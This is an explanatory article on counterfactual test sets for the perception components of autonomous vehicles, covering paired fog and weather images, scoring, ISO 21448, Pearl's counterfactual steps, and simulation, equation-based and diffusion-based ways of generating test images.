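# Counterfactual test sets for perception components in safety-critical autonomous systems

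## What is a counterfactual test set, and why is ordinary test data not enough?

A counterfactual test set is a collection of paired inputs for testing an autonomous system's perception component, the part that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Each pair, called a counterfactual test case, consists of a source input, such as a camera image, a laser scanner's point cloud or a simulated scene, and a second version that differs in one chosen condition, such as the weather, the light or the colour of an obstacle. Everything else should stay the same. Engineers run the component on both versions and check whether it still responds correctly. Most published work on such tests concerns road vehicles, and much of it uses other names, including metamorphic testing, controlled image editing and paired simulation.

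A car has a forward-facing camera and a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled street images to detect people. When the detector reports someone in the car's path, the car brakes automatically. On a clear day, the camera records a woman in a grey coat stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead, and the detector finds her. The test case adds an image of the same woman on the same street at the same instant, but in fog. If the detector misses her in this image, the fog is the likely cause, because nothing else should have changed, though ensuring that takes real work. A foggy photograph of a different street could not support that inference.

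### How testers score a detector

For every image, the detector outputs a list of rectangular bounding boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers compare these with boxes drawn by human annotators. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the annotator's box around the woman is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 20 pixels, it drops to 3,000/7,000, or 0.43. In many benchmarks, a pedestrian counts as found if the IoU is 0.5 or more, so the 20-pixel shift would count as a miss even though the detector responded to her presence.

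The false negative rate is the share of real pedestrians that the component fails to report. Lowering the confidence cut-off reduces this rate but makes the car brake more often for shadows, so a false negative rate is hard to interpret without its two thresholds. One missed frame does not necessarily cause a crash. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 40 metres but detects her at 30, the car can stop in time. If fog delays the detection until she is 15 metres away, the car reaches her at more than 30 km/h.

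### How a good average hides a bad condition

Suppose an ordinary test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 happen to be standing in fog.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| Fog | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 139 | 1.39% |

The overall miss rate of 1.39% looks respectable. It would be 1% if the detector did as well in fog as in clear weather, so its poor performance in fog adds only 0.39 percentage points. A different detector that missed 138 people in clear weather and one in fog would have the same overall rate, and nobody could tell the two detectors apart from that figure alone.

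*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the car supplier Bosch, lists this reliance on averages as a separate safety concern. It adds that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects makes the detector look better than it is, and that standard scoring gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car. Rare events also matter out of proportion to their number, because a severe one can contribute as much risk as a frequent, mild one.

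Reporting each condition separately, as the table does, helps, but combinations of conditions soon have too few examples to test. If 1% of pedestrians stand in fog, 5% appear at night and 5% are half hidden, and these conditions occur independently, then about one pedestrian in 40,000 meets all three. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would probably contain none.

The foggy images may also differ from the others in ways besides fog. They may come from early mornings on a country road, with people in dark clothes far from the camera, in which case the 40% could reflect distance or clothing as much as fog. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, found this problem with images from Carla, an open-source driving simulator. Their table had 24,424 entries, one per visible pedestrian, each listing a network's IoU on that person and details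 such as distance and visibility. The network did worse on some of the simulator's 3D pedestrian models than on others, but the 3D model itself was the reason in only some cases. In the rest, the gap came from other differences between the groups.

Pairing addresses both problems, because the tester decides how many foggy pedestrians there are and each one also appears in a matching clear-weather image. Every pair has one of four outcomes: the detector finds the person in both images, only in the clear one, only in the foggy one, or in neither. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) defines a score based on such pairs, the proportion of correct conserved predictions. Of the source inputs the model got right, it is the share the model also gets right after the change. If the detector finds 990 of 1,000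 people in clear images and finds 594 of those 990 in fog, the score is 60%.

They scored this way because their classifiers had learned from real photographs, while their test images came from a simulated kitchen in which they varied one thing at a time: an object's pose or size, the camera's angle, or how much of the object was hidden. Two networks of equal size, ConvNext-S and Swin-S, scored 83.1% and 83.2% on a standard set of real photographs, but 27.7% and 22.1% on the simulated images. Part of that drop may have come from the simulation itself rather than from pose or size. Leaving out the objects that a network failed to recognise even in their easiest presentation removes much of this effect, but not all of it, because a network that only just recognises simulated objects may also be more sensitive to rotation. Still, the paired scores showed differences that the near-identical averages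 had hidden. ConvNext networks were on average more robust to changes of pose, and Swin networks did better when an obstacle hid most of the object.

### Fog as a safety problem

In the foggy example, the car fails to brake even though the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind, which arise from gaps in a system's specification or from the limits of its performance. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is current, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

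A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and time of day, in which its makers specify that it should work. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway.

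According to Abrecht and colleagues, a triggering condition activates a weakness in a neural network, the weakness produces a wrong output, and the wrong output may or may not lead to dangerous behaviour by the vehicle. In the running example, fog activates the detector's weakness in detecting low-contrast figures, the box around the woman disappears, and the car drives on. An error can also be harmless. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops.

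The acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk for the vehicle as a whole, for instance one accident per a given number of kilometres, which engineers can derive from traffic statistics. It does not cover individual detections, so engineers must derive a limit on the detector's misses separately. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Results from a counterfactual test set can be part of that evidence.

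Whether a miss in fog counts against the detector depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD excludes dense fog, the miss doesn't count, though the car then needs a way to recognise that it has left the ODD. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated run with cloud cover and rain at 100%, fog density at 57% and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. The perception system failed to give reliable output within the safety margin, and the study places these conditions far outside the system's ODD. Another run had no cloud, rain or fog, and the sun was at 75 degrees. Comparing such runs helps to map where a system stops working, but it cannot show whether fog, rain, cloud or low sun caused the failure, because all four settings differ between the runs. A counterfactual test case for fog would change only the fog density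 and keep the other settings fixed.

### Pearl's three steps

In ordinary usage, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, computes such claims from a causal model in three steps. Abduction infers the unobserved facts of the case from the observations. Action changes one variable, overriding whatever would normally set it. Prediction runs the altered model forward with the inferred facts still in place.

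Skipping the abduction step can give the wrong probability, as an example from Pearl shows. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a room has both or neither. If someone walks into such rooms at random and strikes a match regardless of the coin, a fire starts half the time. But if no fire is burning in a particular room, the coin must have come up "neither". That room has no oxygen, so the probability that striking a match would have started a fire there is zero rather than one half.

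Collecting photographs of foggy streets is like walking into rooms at random, because it measures how the detector does in fog in general. A counterfactual test case concerns one street and one woman. Write the clear image as *x* = *f*(*w*, *u*), where *w* is the weather, *u* is everything else about the scene and the camera, and *f* is the physical process that turns the two into pixels. The steps are then:

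1. Abduction: from *x* and the knowledge that *w* was "clear", work out *u*, including the distance to every surface, the woman's pose, the reflectance of her coat and the noise in the sensor.
2. Action: set *w* to "fog".
3. Prediction: compute the new image *x*′ = *f*(fog, *u*).

The tester runs the detector on *x* and *x*′ and compares the results.

Nobody can do this exactly with a real photograph. Fog hides distant things more than near ones, so *u* has to include depth, which a single photograph does not record. We also have only approximations of *f*, such as a formula for fog or a trained image generator.

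Better tools alone would not remove this difficulty. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine what the counterfactual image would be, even with a correct diagram of which features cause which. Different causal models can fit every recorded image equally well and still predict different versions of this street in fog, because no camera has recorded the same instant in both kinds of weather. An edited photograph is therefore one plausible foggy version among many. Pan and Bareinboim aim for a weaker goal, a method that provably preserves the features the user cares about and lets the rest vary. This is sensible for a pedestrian test, because the edit mainly has to preserve the woman's position, size and pose.

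They also discuss knock-on effects. In their example, making a face older should turn the hair grey, because age causes grey hair. It should not turn a woman into a man, although a poorly designed image editor will do that if the older people in its training images were mostly men. Similarly, fog causes drivers to switch on their headlights but does not strip the leaves from trees, though a generator trained on fog images taken mainly in November may remove them. Pearl's procedure would let the headlights come on, whereas a test case that changes only the fog would keep them off. Keeping them off isolates the fog's effect on the detector, while letting them come on is closer to what the car will encounter. Either choice is defensible, provided the test's documentation records it.

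Several recent image generators follow the three steps explicitly. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) runs a text-to-image model backwards to recover a hidden code for the photograph, changes the chosen attribute and any attributes that depend on it, and generates a new image from the same code. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme and checks it by three properties that any true counterfactual must have. For a street photograph, an edit that changes nothing should return the original, adding fog and then removing it should also return the original, and a separate classifier should recognise the added fog as fog. These properties are necessary but not sufficient, because a generator could satisfy all three and still get the fog's density at 40 metres wrong.

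Much of this does not apply in simulation. ISO notes that a complete scene, with every entity in it, can exist only in a simulator, because sensors on the road give a partial and possibly mistaken picture. In a simulator, the engineer specifies *u* instead of inferring it, and can render the scene again with a different *w*. This gives an exact counterfactual about the simulated world, but does not establish how the detector would behave in the real one.

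### Explanations, attacks, corruptions and misbehaving drivers

Counterfactual explanations work in the opposite direction from counterfactual test sets. They fix the change in output in advance and search for a change in input that produces it. Someone who wants to know why the detector missed the woman looks for the smallest change that would have led the detector to find her, such as a lighter coat. As Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, many of these methods use the model's own gradients (which describe how its output responds to small changes in its input), much as an attacker would, but add constraints, for example that the altered input should resemble real data or that few features should change. In a counterfactual test set, the tester fixes the input change before looking at any model, so the same set can be used to test several detectors or successive versions of one.

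An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, often by amounts too small to see. One case from Abrecht and colleagues is a patch in the scene that makes a network overlook a stop sign. They treat adversarial inputs and bad weather alike as things that expose a network's brittleness, but the two are very different for estimating risk. Optimising against the detector finds the worst input, which may never occur on a road unless an attacker puts it there, and ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. In contrast, weather records can show how often fog occurs, so a failure rate in fog can be used to calculate accidents per kilometre.

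Generic image-corruption benchmarks come closest to counterfactual test sets. They also pair each image with altered copies, usually by adding noise, blur, compression artefacts or artificial haze at a few fixed strengths. But "Haze, level 3" does not translate into metres of visibility, so nobody can tell whether it lies inside the ODD or how often a car will meet it. The haze is also equally thick everywhere, so it obscures a woman 40 metres away no more than a kerb five metres away, whereas real haze obscures distant objects more. Ruiz and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier research on occlusion, which imitated it by deleting patches from images. This is convenient but not very realistic, so they instead moved a solid object between the simulated camera and its target.

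Counterfactual traffic scenarios change what other road users do. In *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) replay recorded traffic while gradually increasing one kind of misbehaviour, such as how long a driver looks away. The safety margin is the smallest amount of misbehaviour that makes a collision appreciably likely. It measures how well the automated car drives and how dangerous its surroundings are, but not whether the car's camera would have detected a pedestrian in fog.

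*Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark in Carla, only partly qualifies as a counterfactual test set for perception. It pairs changed scenarios with unchanged counterparts, and some of the changes would suit a perception test. In one, a printed picture of a walking child appears on a bus stop or an advertisement, and the car should ignore it. But the benchmark scores the whole driving system, so a car may pass because its detector did not mistake the picture for a child, or because its path-planning software disregarded a false detection. Also, if the car brakes in only one version, its camera records different views from then on, so the later images no longer form pairs.

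## How are counterfactual test cases generated?

Testers can produce a counterfactual image, such as the foggy version of the street with the woman on the kerb, in four main ways. A simulator can render the scene twice, a formula can add fog to a photograph, a trained image generator can repaint the whole photograph, or an inpainting model can repaint one region to add or remove an object. Testers control everything in a simulated scene, somewhat less when a formula alters a photograph, and least when a neural network generates the new pixels.

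### Rendering a simulated scene twice

Ruiz and colleagues write a simulated image as *x* = *g*(*θ*, *ψ*, *κ*), where *g* is the simulator and *θ* is the parameter under test. The variable *ψ* specifies the object, the lighting and any obstacle, and *κ* covers the rest, such as the furniture and the camera's focal length. A test case is a pair of images with different *θ* but the same *ψ* and *κ*.

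They used this scheme in 2022 to build the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, which has 272,000 images of everyday objects such as bananas, laptops and frying pans. The objects are 92 3D models, all shown in the same kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. Five subsets vary one parameter each:

- the object's rotation about its vertical axis, in steps of 15 degrees
- the camera's position on a circle around the object, in steps of 30 degrees
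- the camera's elevation, from level with the object to directly above it, in steps of 5 degrees
- the object's size, from full scale down to a fifth of it
- the position of an obstacle (a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block) that slides across the camera's line of sight.

Each subset is used to test, for example, whether a network still recognises the object from above, and has its own easy reference view for the paired score. For elevation, the reference was a camera looking down at 45 degrees. The best network, a large ConvNext trained on an extended set of photographs, was still right in about 73% of the cases it had classified correctly at 45 degrees when the camera moved directly overhead.

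The comparison between ConvNext and Swin is now dated, but ConvNext was clearly better at recognising small objects in three of the five pairs of equal-sized networks, and Swin was slightly better on very small objects in the other two. Larger networks and more varied training data helped against every variation.

Changing a single simulator parameter can change two conditions in the image. In many of the lighting set-ups used by Ruiz and colleagues, light enters through a window behind the object, so moving the camera around the object changes both the view and the light. They therefore also rotated the object in front of a fixed camera. ConvNext's lead over Swin shrank, which suggests that part of the lead had come from handling the light better. Lowering the sun on a simulated street to create glare would likewise lengthen the shadows.

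Simulated labels are exact because the simulator stores the position of every object, and making further versions of a finished scene takes little work. Most of the work is in building the scenes and 3D models, which limit how varied the test set can be. Ruiz and colleagues had to discard seven of their original 99 models for poor quality or inconsistent size.

A newer technique avoids this by starting from a recorded drive. Software fits many small, blurred ellipsoids, called Gaussians, to the sensor data and then renders the scene from a position the sensor never occupied. *Instant LiDAR* (2026) does this for LiDAR, the laser scanner that produces point clouds. It tested the method on six recorded scenes by moving the virtual scanner 3 metres to the left and running an object detector on the rendered point clouds. It scored the detections by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and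 falls with missed objects and false alarms. The method beat two other methods on vehicles in all six scenes and on pedestrians in five. In the remaining scene, which had nine labelled pedestrian boxes, all three methods scored zero on pedestrians.

Even with the scanner at its recorded positions, the detector's average precision was only 0.524 for vehicles and 0.336 for pedestrians. Before testing whether a detector would still work with the scanner mounted elsewhere on the car, a tester should therefore compare the detector's results on the real scan and on the unshifted reconstruction. Otherwise, the tester would blame the new scanner position when the detector missed a pedestrian because of the reconstruction.

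### Adding fog with an equation

With a real photograph, the street, the woman and the camera's own imperfections are already there, and the tester only has to model what changes. For fog, the usual model is Koschmieder's law:

*I*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) · *t*(*x*) + *A* · (1 − *t*(*x*)), with *t*(*x*) = e^(−*β*·*d*(*x*))

*J*(*x*) is the brightness of pixel *x* in the clear image, and *I*(*x*) is its brightness in fog. *d*(*x*) is the distance to the surface at that pixel, and *β* is the density of the fog. The transmission *t*(*x*) is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. The fog partly replaces the lost light with airlight, *A*, which is daylight that droplets scatter towards the lens. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 0.05, which is roughly 3/*β*. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1,000 metres, which corresponds to *β*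 = 0.003 per metre.

Suppose the woman's grey coat has a brightness of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the pavement beside her has 0.50, both are 40 metres away, and the airlight is 0.75.

| | Clear | Visibility 150 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog density *β*, per metre | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Transmission *t* at 40 m | 1 | 0.449 | 0.091 |
| Coat | 0.30 | 0.548 | 0.709 |
| Pavement | 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.727 |
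| Difference | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.018 |

For the coat at 150 metres' visibility, the sum is 0.30 × 0.449 + 0.75 × 0.551 = 0.548. In an image with 256 brightness levels, the difference between coat and pavement shrinks from 51 levels to 23, and then to fewer than five. Her outline and pose stay the same because the equation changes only the brightness of pixels, not their position.

The difficulty is that a photograph records neither *d* nor *A*. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, describe a pipeline called Clear2Fog that estimates both. They built it mainly to make training data, but a clear image and its foggy version also form a test case. For camera images it works as follows:

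1. A neural network called Depth Pro estimates the distance to every pixel from the image alone.
2. The software converts the visibility that the user has chosen into *β*.
3. It picks out the pixels more than 1,000 metres away, which are mostly sky, and takes a first estimate of *A* from them. It then forces the brightness of *A* into the range from 0.637 to 0.856 and gives red, green and blue the same value.
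4. It applies the equation to each pixel.

Step 3 avoids the bluish or greenish fog that earlier methods produced. Real fog has little colour because its droplets are large enough to scatter all colours of light about equally. Mohamed and Huang took their brightness range from more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog. In the example above, moving *A* from the bottom of that range to the top raises the coat's value from 0.486 to 0.606 but leaves the difference between coat and pavement at 0.090. The range does not cover fog at night, when the light comes from headlights and street lamps.

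Errors in distance are more troublesome. Mohamed and Huang also tried Marigold-DC, which fills in the gaps between LiDAR measurements. On a standard driving dataset, its root-mean-square error was 1.9 metres, against 3.9 metres for Depth Pro. But it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, so the equation would leave the sky too clear behind a foggy street. They chose Depth Pro, which gets the sky right and takes 1.1 seconds per image instead of 25.7. On one graphics processor, their 270,000 training images would take three and a half days with Depth Pro and 80 days with Marigold-DC.

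The drawback is an average error of about 15% in the distances that the dataset can check. Since the equation contains only the product of *β* and *d*, placing the woman 15% too close has the same effect on her pixels as raising the visibility from 150 metres to 176, and placing her 15% too far away has the same effect as lowering it to 130. A test case labelled "150 metres" is therefore approximate for any particular pedestrian, even though the user entered an exact number.

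A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, so at 150 metres' visibility the echo from the woman has 0.449 × 0.449, or about 20%, of its clear-weather strength. The fog also sends back an echo, and Clear2Fog compares the two for each point in the scan. If the object's echo is stronger, Clear2Fog leaves the point in place and only lowers its intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, it moves the point closer to the scanner, which creates a phantom point in mid-air. Clear2Fog uses the same visibility setting for both sensors, so the fog in the image matches the fog in the scan.

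Mohamed and Huang labelled each foggy image with the boxes that annotators had drawn for the clear one. This works for the woman at 40 metres. But when visibility is 50 metres, only 0.0001 of the light from a pedestrian 150 metres away reaches the camera, which leaves no trace of the pedestrian in the image. Because the box is still there, a detector that reports nothing is scored as missing the pedestrian. Any test set made this way needs a rule for objects that the fog hides completely.

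The method also assumes the fog is equally dense everywhere, although some earlier work Mohamed and Huang review adds random patches. It does not change the traffic either, whereas they note that real fog keeps cars and pedestrians off the streets. The share of pedestrians missed in the synthetic set therefore does not estimate the share missed on real foggy days.

### From image filters to diffusion models

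Fog is unusually easy to simulate because a short equation can describe how it changes an image. No equation that short covers rain, which puts drops on the lens, makes the road reflective and darkens the sky. For conditions like rain, testers first used image filters and then neural networks that learn what rain looks like.

*DeepTest* (2017) is an example of the filter stage. The tool altered images from a car's camera by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring or rotating them, or adding fog and rain effects. It then checked a driving model's outputs against metamorphic relations, which state how the outputs for an image and its altered version should be related. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports an objection from the developers of a rival tool that such filters cannot reproduce complex weather. For example, an overlay can add streaks of rain to an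 image without making the road look wet.

*DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. It was trained on YouTube images of heavy snow and hard rain to turn ordinary driving scenes into scenes like these. The training did not require photographs of the same street in both kinds of weather. *DeepRoad* tested three openly available driving models and found thousands of cases in which a model behaved differently on the original and altered versions of a scene. These cases measure inconsistent driving behaviour, not how often a detector would have missed a pedestrian.

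A network trained on unmatched images can remove the leaves from trees when it changes the weather, as in the November example. Each condition also requires its own image collection and training run.

Diffusion models removed the second problem. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step while a text description steers the result. Because developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned pictures, one model can handle snow, dusk and red cars without further training. Baresi, Hu and colleagues, in *DILLEMA*, built a test generator on this basis. It has five steps:

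1. **Caption.** A captioning model describes the source image in words, for example as a foggy, dark street with a grey car.
2. **Keywords.** A language model receives the caption and a description of the task, and picks out what could change without affecting the correct answer. Here that is the car's colour, the fog and the darkness, but not the presence of the car.
3. **Alternatives.** The language model suggests replacements, such as white for grey, snowy for foggy and bright for dark.
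4. **Counterfactual caption.** The language model rewrites the caption. Replacing single words would not be enough, because changing "tundra" to "desert" in a caption about snow would leave a desert covered in snow.
5. **Image.** A diffusion model generates a picture from the new caption. An add-on called ControlNet keeps it close to the edges found in the source image, so that the car and the road stay where they were.

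The diffusion model keeps only the edges of the original image and repaints every pixel, including those unrelated to the new caption. The example also changes three conditions at once. Baresi and colleagues can limit the number of replacements to one, which a counterfactual test set would need.

Generating 125,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 10,000 from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, took about 120 hours on one graphics processor. Paid online workers then checked whether the labelled objects were still there. Five people judged each image, and an answer counted only if at least four agreed. Of 300 random ImageNet images, 299 passed. Among 100 driving images, the road was still there in 98.9% of those with an agreed answer. All 24 images with vehicles passed, but only 11 of the 13 with pedestrians did.

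The raters also looked at 100 ImageNet pictures that the network ResNet18 had misclassified, and only 82.7% were valid. Some gap is expected, because a ruined picture is more likely to be misclassified, but the two results are inconsistent. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the generated images. If 17% of those were invalid, then at least 9% of all the images were invalid, and about 28 of the 300 random ones should have failed the check instead of one. The raters may have applied a stricter standard to the second batch. Either way, a tester examining a particular failure should use the 82.7% figure.

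Pedestrians matter most for driving. Baresi and colleagues tested a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. It correctly labelled 72% of pedestrian pixels in the original images and 38% in the edited ones. If the generator erased or garbled two pedestrians in 13, that explains some of the drop. Thirteen images is a very small sample, so the result is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

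More recent editors need only the photograph and a written instruction, not a caption. *SparseWAM* (2026), which presents a driving model, used the editor FLUX.2 to make 400 pairs in each of four categories: night, rain, an added pedestrian and a removed vehicle. The rain instruction asked for "heavy rain with a wet road surface", with the layout and all objects unchanged, and the night instruction asked for street lights to be on. Specifying some of the knock-on effects in this way is good practice. Source images were also selected by rule. Removing a vehicle, for example, required a frame with one in the car's own lane, 5 to 30 metres ahead. But "heavy rain" does not specify a rainfall rate, so the editor can render it differently from one picture to the next.

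### Editing one attribute of one object

A tester may want to change only the colour of a woman's coat. Ordinary text-guided editors are poor at this because they also change the surroundings. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. It is a serious fault in a test image, since the altered surroundings, rather than the new colour, may cause a segmentation model to fail.

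The Gen4Seg pipeline first captions the photograph and uses a language model to change one attribute in the caption. It then runs a diffusion model backwards to find the noise from which it would regenerate the photograph. One generation run starts from this noise and rebuilds the original picture. A second starts from the same noise but follows the new caption, reusing internal features from the first run to preserve the layout. A mask marks the object's pixels. The software steers the edit towards the masked area and, at every step, restores the original content outside it. ControlNet keeps the edited picture aligned with the existing label map, so it doesn't need to be labelled again.

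To change an object's size or position, the software scales and shifts the object's pixels and label, and a diffusion model fills the gap left behind. For example, scaling by 0.8 and then shifting 30 pixels to the right moves a pixel and its label from (100, 200) to (110, 160). This method treats the photograph as a flat picture. On a street, a pedestrian who moves up the image has usually moved further away and should also shrink, so a driving test would have to change position and size together.

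Some edits still fail, so Yin and colleagues filter the images in two stages before making a final selection by hand. They first discard whole images that do not match the new caption or have drifted too far from the original. Then they run a separate segmentation model on the remaining images and drop any pixel where the model's error is more than twice, or less than half, the average for that class on real images. This second filter has a drawback for safety testing, because a pixel can have a large error either because the edit is faulty or because the new condition is difficult, and the filter removes both.

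As a control, Yin and colleagues passed every photograph through the diffusion model without changing its caption, then tested 13 segmentation models on the results. They scored the models by mean IoU, computed on regions instead of boxes and averaged over the classes. On photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, the average score fell from 84.4% to 83.2%, so the processing alone lowered it by 1.2 points. The score fell to 80.5% with new colours, 79.6% with new weather, 76.2% with a new artistic style and 60.0% with new materials, such as wood or stone. Moving or shrinking objects lowered it by at most about three points.

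The large effect of material fits other evidence that these networks rely heavily on texture, but a car will not encounter a wooden bus. For appearance edits, Yin and colleagues also used only photographs in which the largest object fills more than 20% of the image. The woman's box of 50 by 100 pixels would fill about 0.25% of a two-megapixel image. Before using such edits to test a pedestrian detector, one would need to check whether they remain as clean on a figure that small.

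### Putting an object in

Inpainting means repainting a chosen region so that it fits its surroundings. To insert an object into a driving scene, a tester has to specify how far away it is and which way it faces, and a flat mask on the image leaves both open. If the car has a LiDAR, the object also has to appear in the point cloud at the same place. Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MObI*, handle both sensors together:

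1. The tester chooses a recorded scene, places a 3D box where the object should stand, and supplies one reference photograph of the object.
2. The software converts the LiDAR scan into a range image, whose pixels store distance and reflected intensity, and blanks out the region of the box in both the camera image and the range image.
3. A single diffusion model fills in both gaps, guided by the photograph and the corners of the box. Connections between its camera and LiDAR parts help to keep the two consistent.
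4. The software pastes the new region into the photograph and replaces the laser points that belong to the object.

If the reference photograph is empty, the model fills the gap with background, which deletes an object instead of inserting one. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (Buburuzan, 2025) adapts the general approach to mammograms, where the inserted object is an anomaly in the tissue.

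To check whether inserted objects end up where they should, Buburuzan and colleagues replaced 372 real cars and pedestrians with generated versions of themselves and ran an existing detector on the scenes. For cars, the average position error rose from 0.15 to 0.30 metres and the direction error from about 1 degree to 9. For pedestrians, the position error rose from 0.10 to 0.14 metres. These changes are small for most purposes, but the figures exclude any generated objects that the detector missed. The detector's overall precision on pedestrians fell only from 0.873 to 0.863, but this average includes the untouched pedestrians in the same scenes.

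The method does worst on the unusual cases that testers most want. Given a photograph of a horse, the model produced a brown car, because its developers had trained it only on cars and pedestrians. It can also fail when an object is in an implausible place, such as a truck on the pavement. Because it repaints the whole box, it sometimes alters other things behind the object. Its developers trained it on objects with boxes of at least 100 by 100 pixels, which would exclude the woman at 40 metres.

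### Taking an object out

Testers can remove an object from a scene to check whether a detector still reports it, or whether the detector relied on it to recognise another object. *BeyondMasks* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from video, defines the task as an intervention whose result should show the scene as if the object had never been there. The edit must therefore also remove traces outside the object's outline, such as its shadow and reflections.

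Edits involving physical contact are harder still. *VOID* (2026) gives an example in which an ordinary inpainting model removes the middle tiles from a falling row of dominoes, and the later tiles fall anyway. Similarly, if a tester erases a car that has just braked, the driver behind it still brakes for no visible reason.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for removing objects from driving footage. Five people rated the results from 1 to 5 for realism, removal of the object, removal of its side effects (such as shadows, reflections and glare), and preservation of everything else. The averages were 3.40 for DiffuEraser, 3.65 for RORem and 4.61 for ObjectClear. ObjectClear can extend the edit beyond the mask to remove side effects, and it scored 4.67 on that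 criterion, compared with 3.21 and 3.44 for the other two.

Even with the best method, Manalu and colleagues needed a good deal of manual work. They reviewed and corrected the automatic masks, then checked the finished images and discarded any that still contained evidence of the removed object. In one typical reject, the car was gone but the red glow of its tail lights remained on the road. A detector that reported a car there would arguably be responding to real evidence.

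Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used removal on a larger scale. They took 210 front-camera images, each with 6 to 32 detected objects, from the public driving dataset nuScenes. One network detected the objects, a second traced their outlines, and an image generator from Google removed them one at a time, which gave 3,062 pairs of images with and without an object. They then ran Alpamayo 1, a model that predicts the car's path, on both images in each pair and measured how far the predicted path moved on average.

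Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights moved it by 0.76 metres and green ones by 0.23, though the colour was identifiable for only 119 of the 531 lights. The results for individual objects were much less stable. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by influence, with a tennis racket ranking first in one scene. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank across runs, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there.

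Because the model outputs a path, a small shift after an object is removed could mean that the model never detected the object, or that it did but the path didn't need to change. A detector would be easier to test this way, but the procedure would need two changes. First, Panda and colleagues used a detector to select which objects to remove, so a pedestrian that this detector misses can never enter the test set. Selecting objects from human annotations would avoid that. Second, they attribute changes in the output to the missing object rather than to flaws in the repainting. The objects with the most influence were on average far larger than the rest, so the generator had also repainted far more of the picture. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would show how much of the effect comes from the repainting alone.

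### How the methods compare

The sensors in the table are those that each piece of work covered. Simulators in general can also produce LiDAR scans.

| Method | What the tester controls | Main cost | Reliability of labels | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Ruiz and colleagues) | Every parameter of the scene | Building scenes and 3D models; further versions are cheap | Exact | Camera |
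| Reconstructed drive (*Instant LiDAR*) | Position of the sensor | Recorded drives and their reconstruction | Known positions, but pedestrians may be lost in the reconstruction | LiDAR |
| Fog equation (Mohamed and Huang) | Visibility in metres, subject to errors in distance | About a second per image for distances | Positions unchanged; hidden objects keep their labels | Camera and LiDAR |
| GAN (*DeepRoad*) | Choice of a trained condition | An image collection and a training run per condition | Depends on the network leaving objects in place | Camera |
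| Diffusion from a caption (Baresi and colleagues) | Wording of the caption; edges stay similar | About 3 to 9 seconds of processing per image | Pedestrians survived in 11 of 13 images | Camera |
| Attribute editing (Yin and colleagues) | One attribute of a large object, or the weather or style | Automatic filtering and manual selection | Labels carry over or move with the object; the filter drops doubtful pixels | Camera |
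| Insertion (Buburuzan and colleagues) | Object's appearance, position, size and direction | A reference photograph and a 3D box per object | Box known in advance; detected cars about 0.3 m off on average | Camera and LiDAR |
| Removal (Manalu and colleagues) | Which object disappears | Manual review of masks and results | Good only if shadows, reflections and glare go too | Camera |

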